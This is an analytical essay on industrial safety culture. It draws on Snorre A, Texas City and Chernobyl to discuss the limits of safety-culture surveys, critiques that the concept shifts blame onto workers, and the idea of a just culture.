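In 2003 the workers on Snorre A, a Norwegian oil and gas platform, took part in a safety culture survey, and the results were rather good. In November 2004 its operator, Statoil, lost control of a well, and gas rose through the sea and surrounded the platform but did not ignite. In *Assessing safety culture*, Antonsen compared the survey with two investigations of the blowout and found that the survey results gave a very different picture of the organization from the investigations, with no sign of a coming near-catastrophe.

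Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008) blame conditions that the survey evidently did not detect, in which safety-critical work had become caught up in a drive to optimize business performance. They also describe how about 35 people stayed aboard and saved the platform by restoring main power, in violation of several safety regulations, and pumping drilling mud into the well until it was under control. According to Equinor Industriminne, a site about the company's history, the crew decided to restart the main generators at 22.45, little more than an hour after gas was last detected on the platform.

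This is only one platform, and the comparison isn't quite fair to the survey. Investigators who know that a well has blown out will look for failings and find them, and they might have found plenty on platforms where nothing happened. But the case does show that a good score doesn't guarantee safety. Employees may all overlook the same problem, and a questionnaire about their perceptions will then miss it too.

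Interviews and observation are the obvious way to address the limits of questionnaires. Rolfsen (2017), in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, found differences between questionnaire and interview data at Norway's rail administration and suggested that questionnaires alone are insufficient. Even with both kinds of data, the administration's significant efforts at corrective action suffered, in Rolfsen's view, from the same organizational shortcomings they were meant to fix.

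None of these correlations covers severe reactor accidents, because they are too rare. If one happened every 10,000 reactor-years, the United States, with roughly 100 reactors, would average one a century. Even if plants with poor cultures ran ten times the risk of the others, researchers would have to wait far longer than a century to confirm it. They therefore use frequent, minor events and assume that the same weaknesses also cause severe accidents.

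That assumption failed at BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. Silbey recounts that BP relied heavily on individual injury rates, which were improving, and wrongly concluded that it was controlling the hazards of the refining process. A clean record can also mislead. Silbey describes archival research by Scott Sagan that found repeated near misses with American nuclear weapons, even though there had never been an accidental nuclear detonation.

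Accident investigations don't fill the gap. The US National Academies observe that investigators have often traced disasters to culture, from Piper Alpha in 1988 onwards. But investigators study organizations that failed, and they rarely check how many others had the same culture and no disaster.

### Who gets the blame

Silbey's larger, political complaint is that the term "safety culture" helps to move responsibility for accidents back onto individuals, often "the lowest-level actors, with the least authority". From the nineteenth century, industrial societies spread the cost of accidents through insurance, regulation, workers' compensation and unions. Much of this weakened after about 1980, as governments came to favour markets and individual responsibility. Safety culture became a popular topic soon afterwards. Silbey counted more than 2,250 articles mentioning it between 2000 and 2007,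 compared with 570 in the previous decade. Writers on safety culture rarely mention power or conflicting interests. They recommend that leaders pass good values down the hierarchy, but they overlook how the same hierarchy stops bad news from reaching those leaders.

The historical part of this argument is suggestive at best, since two trends can rise together for unrelated reasons, and Silbey claims only an affinity, not a cause. The evidence on blame is also mixed, which weakens the argument, because people can use the term "safety culture" to direct blame upwards. BP's own inquiry into Texas City gave workers' fatigue as a root cause. An independent panel then used the phrase more than 390 times in about 150 pages, but it put the responsibility on the board and traced the fatigue to a policy of routine overtime.

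INSAG's reports also contain evidence for and against Silbey's criticism. INSAG-1 supports it by presenting the accident mainly as a series of operator errors and violations, which the reactor's features made worse. The opening of INSAG-4 also supports it by tracing almost every problem to human error. But INSAG-4 starts its requirements with the legislature, and INSAG-7 found a deficient safety culture throughout the Soviet organizations that designed, operated and regulated reactors. The criticism is stronger on the subject of power. INSAG-4 includes a question about an appeal route for safety warnings that get no response, but it mostly treats authority as a way to spread good attitudes.

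Morrow and colleagues found that answers to their questions about personal responsibility for safety had the weakest links with plant performance. The average answer was 6.54 out of 7. Almost everyone agreed that raising concerns was their job (or knew that this was the right thing to say), so the answers hardly distinguished one plant from another. Answers about management commitment and a questioning attitude were much more informative. A campaign to make workers feel responsible may therefore be promoting a feeling most of them already have.

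Henriqson, Schuler and colleagues (2014), in *The constitution and effects of safety culture as an object*, draw on the French philosopher Michel Foucault and focus less on who gets blamed after an accident than on how the concept of safety culture governs people every day. Once experts have defined a good safety culture, organizations can measure workers against it and correct them, and workers learn to correct themselves. Henriqson and colleagues call this a disciplinary effect, and add that the concept implies everyone should hold the same values.

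INSAG-4 fits this description surprisingly well in places. Individuals are supposed to ask themselves its eleven questions almost automatically, which is self-discipline in Foucault's sense. Yet several of the questions encourage doubt, and INSAG explicitly did not want mechanical obedience. It also isn't clear that such discipline is bad, since most people living near a reactor would want its operators to check themselves. Henriqson and colleagues identify a form of power, but calling it harmful would require evidence that it silences people or makes plants less safe.

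Carl Rollenhagen, a Swedish safety researcher, asked in the title of a 2010 article whether a focus on safety culture can become an excuse for not rethinking the design of technology. Changing behaviour usually costs less than changing equipment, but it only compensates for a hazard that a better design might remove. Chernobyl is close to a perfect example, because INSAG introduced the idea of safety culture in a report that understated the reactor's faults.

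The defence is that culture and design are not really alternatives. Soviet engineers modified the remaining RBMK reactors after the accident, including their control rods, and INSAG-7 treated the long delay in doing so as a failure of safety culture. This is reasonable, but it brings back the problem of vagueness. If neglected engineering also counts as poor culture, a manager can claim to be dealing with it by improving attitudes.

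### Just culture

The usual reply to the charge that safety culture blames workers is the idea of a "just culture". The British psychologist James Reason made it one of four components of a good safety culture in 1997, along with reporting, flexibility and learning. In a just culture, managers punish recklessness but not honest errors, because people who expect punishment will hide their errors. INSAG-4 had recommended much the same balance without explaining how to distinguish recklessness from honest errors. Under Reason's substitution test, if someone else with the same training and information would plausibly have done the same thing in the same situation, there is little point in blaming the individual, and investigators should examine the situation. European aviation law adopted a similar principle in 2014. It protects staff whose actions match their experience and training, but not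 those guilty of gross negligence or wilful violations.

Snorre A shows how hard it can be to draw the line between blameworthy and blameless acts. The people who restored power deliberately broke safety regulations, so they would be culpable under a rule against wilful violations but probably not under the substitution test. If the gas had ignited, an inquiry might have called the same decision reckless.

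Sidney Dekker, who co-wrote the Foucault study, has argued that who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct matters more than where it goes. If managers draw it, Silbey's objection about power still stands. A panel that includes the worker's peers would be fairer. Even then, just culture mostly protects people whose actions come immediately before an accident, and does little to scrutinize earlier decisions in the same way. In 1987 a Soviet court convicted six men over Chernobyl, five of them plant staff and one a state inspector based there. It did not try any of the reactor's designers, who had known about the flaw in the control rods since 1983.
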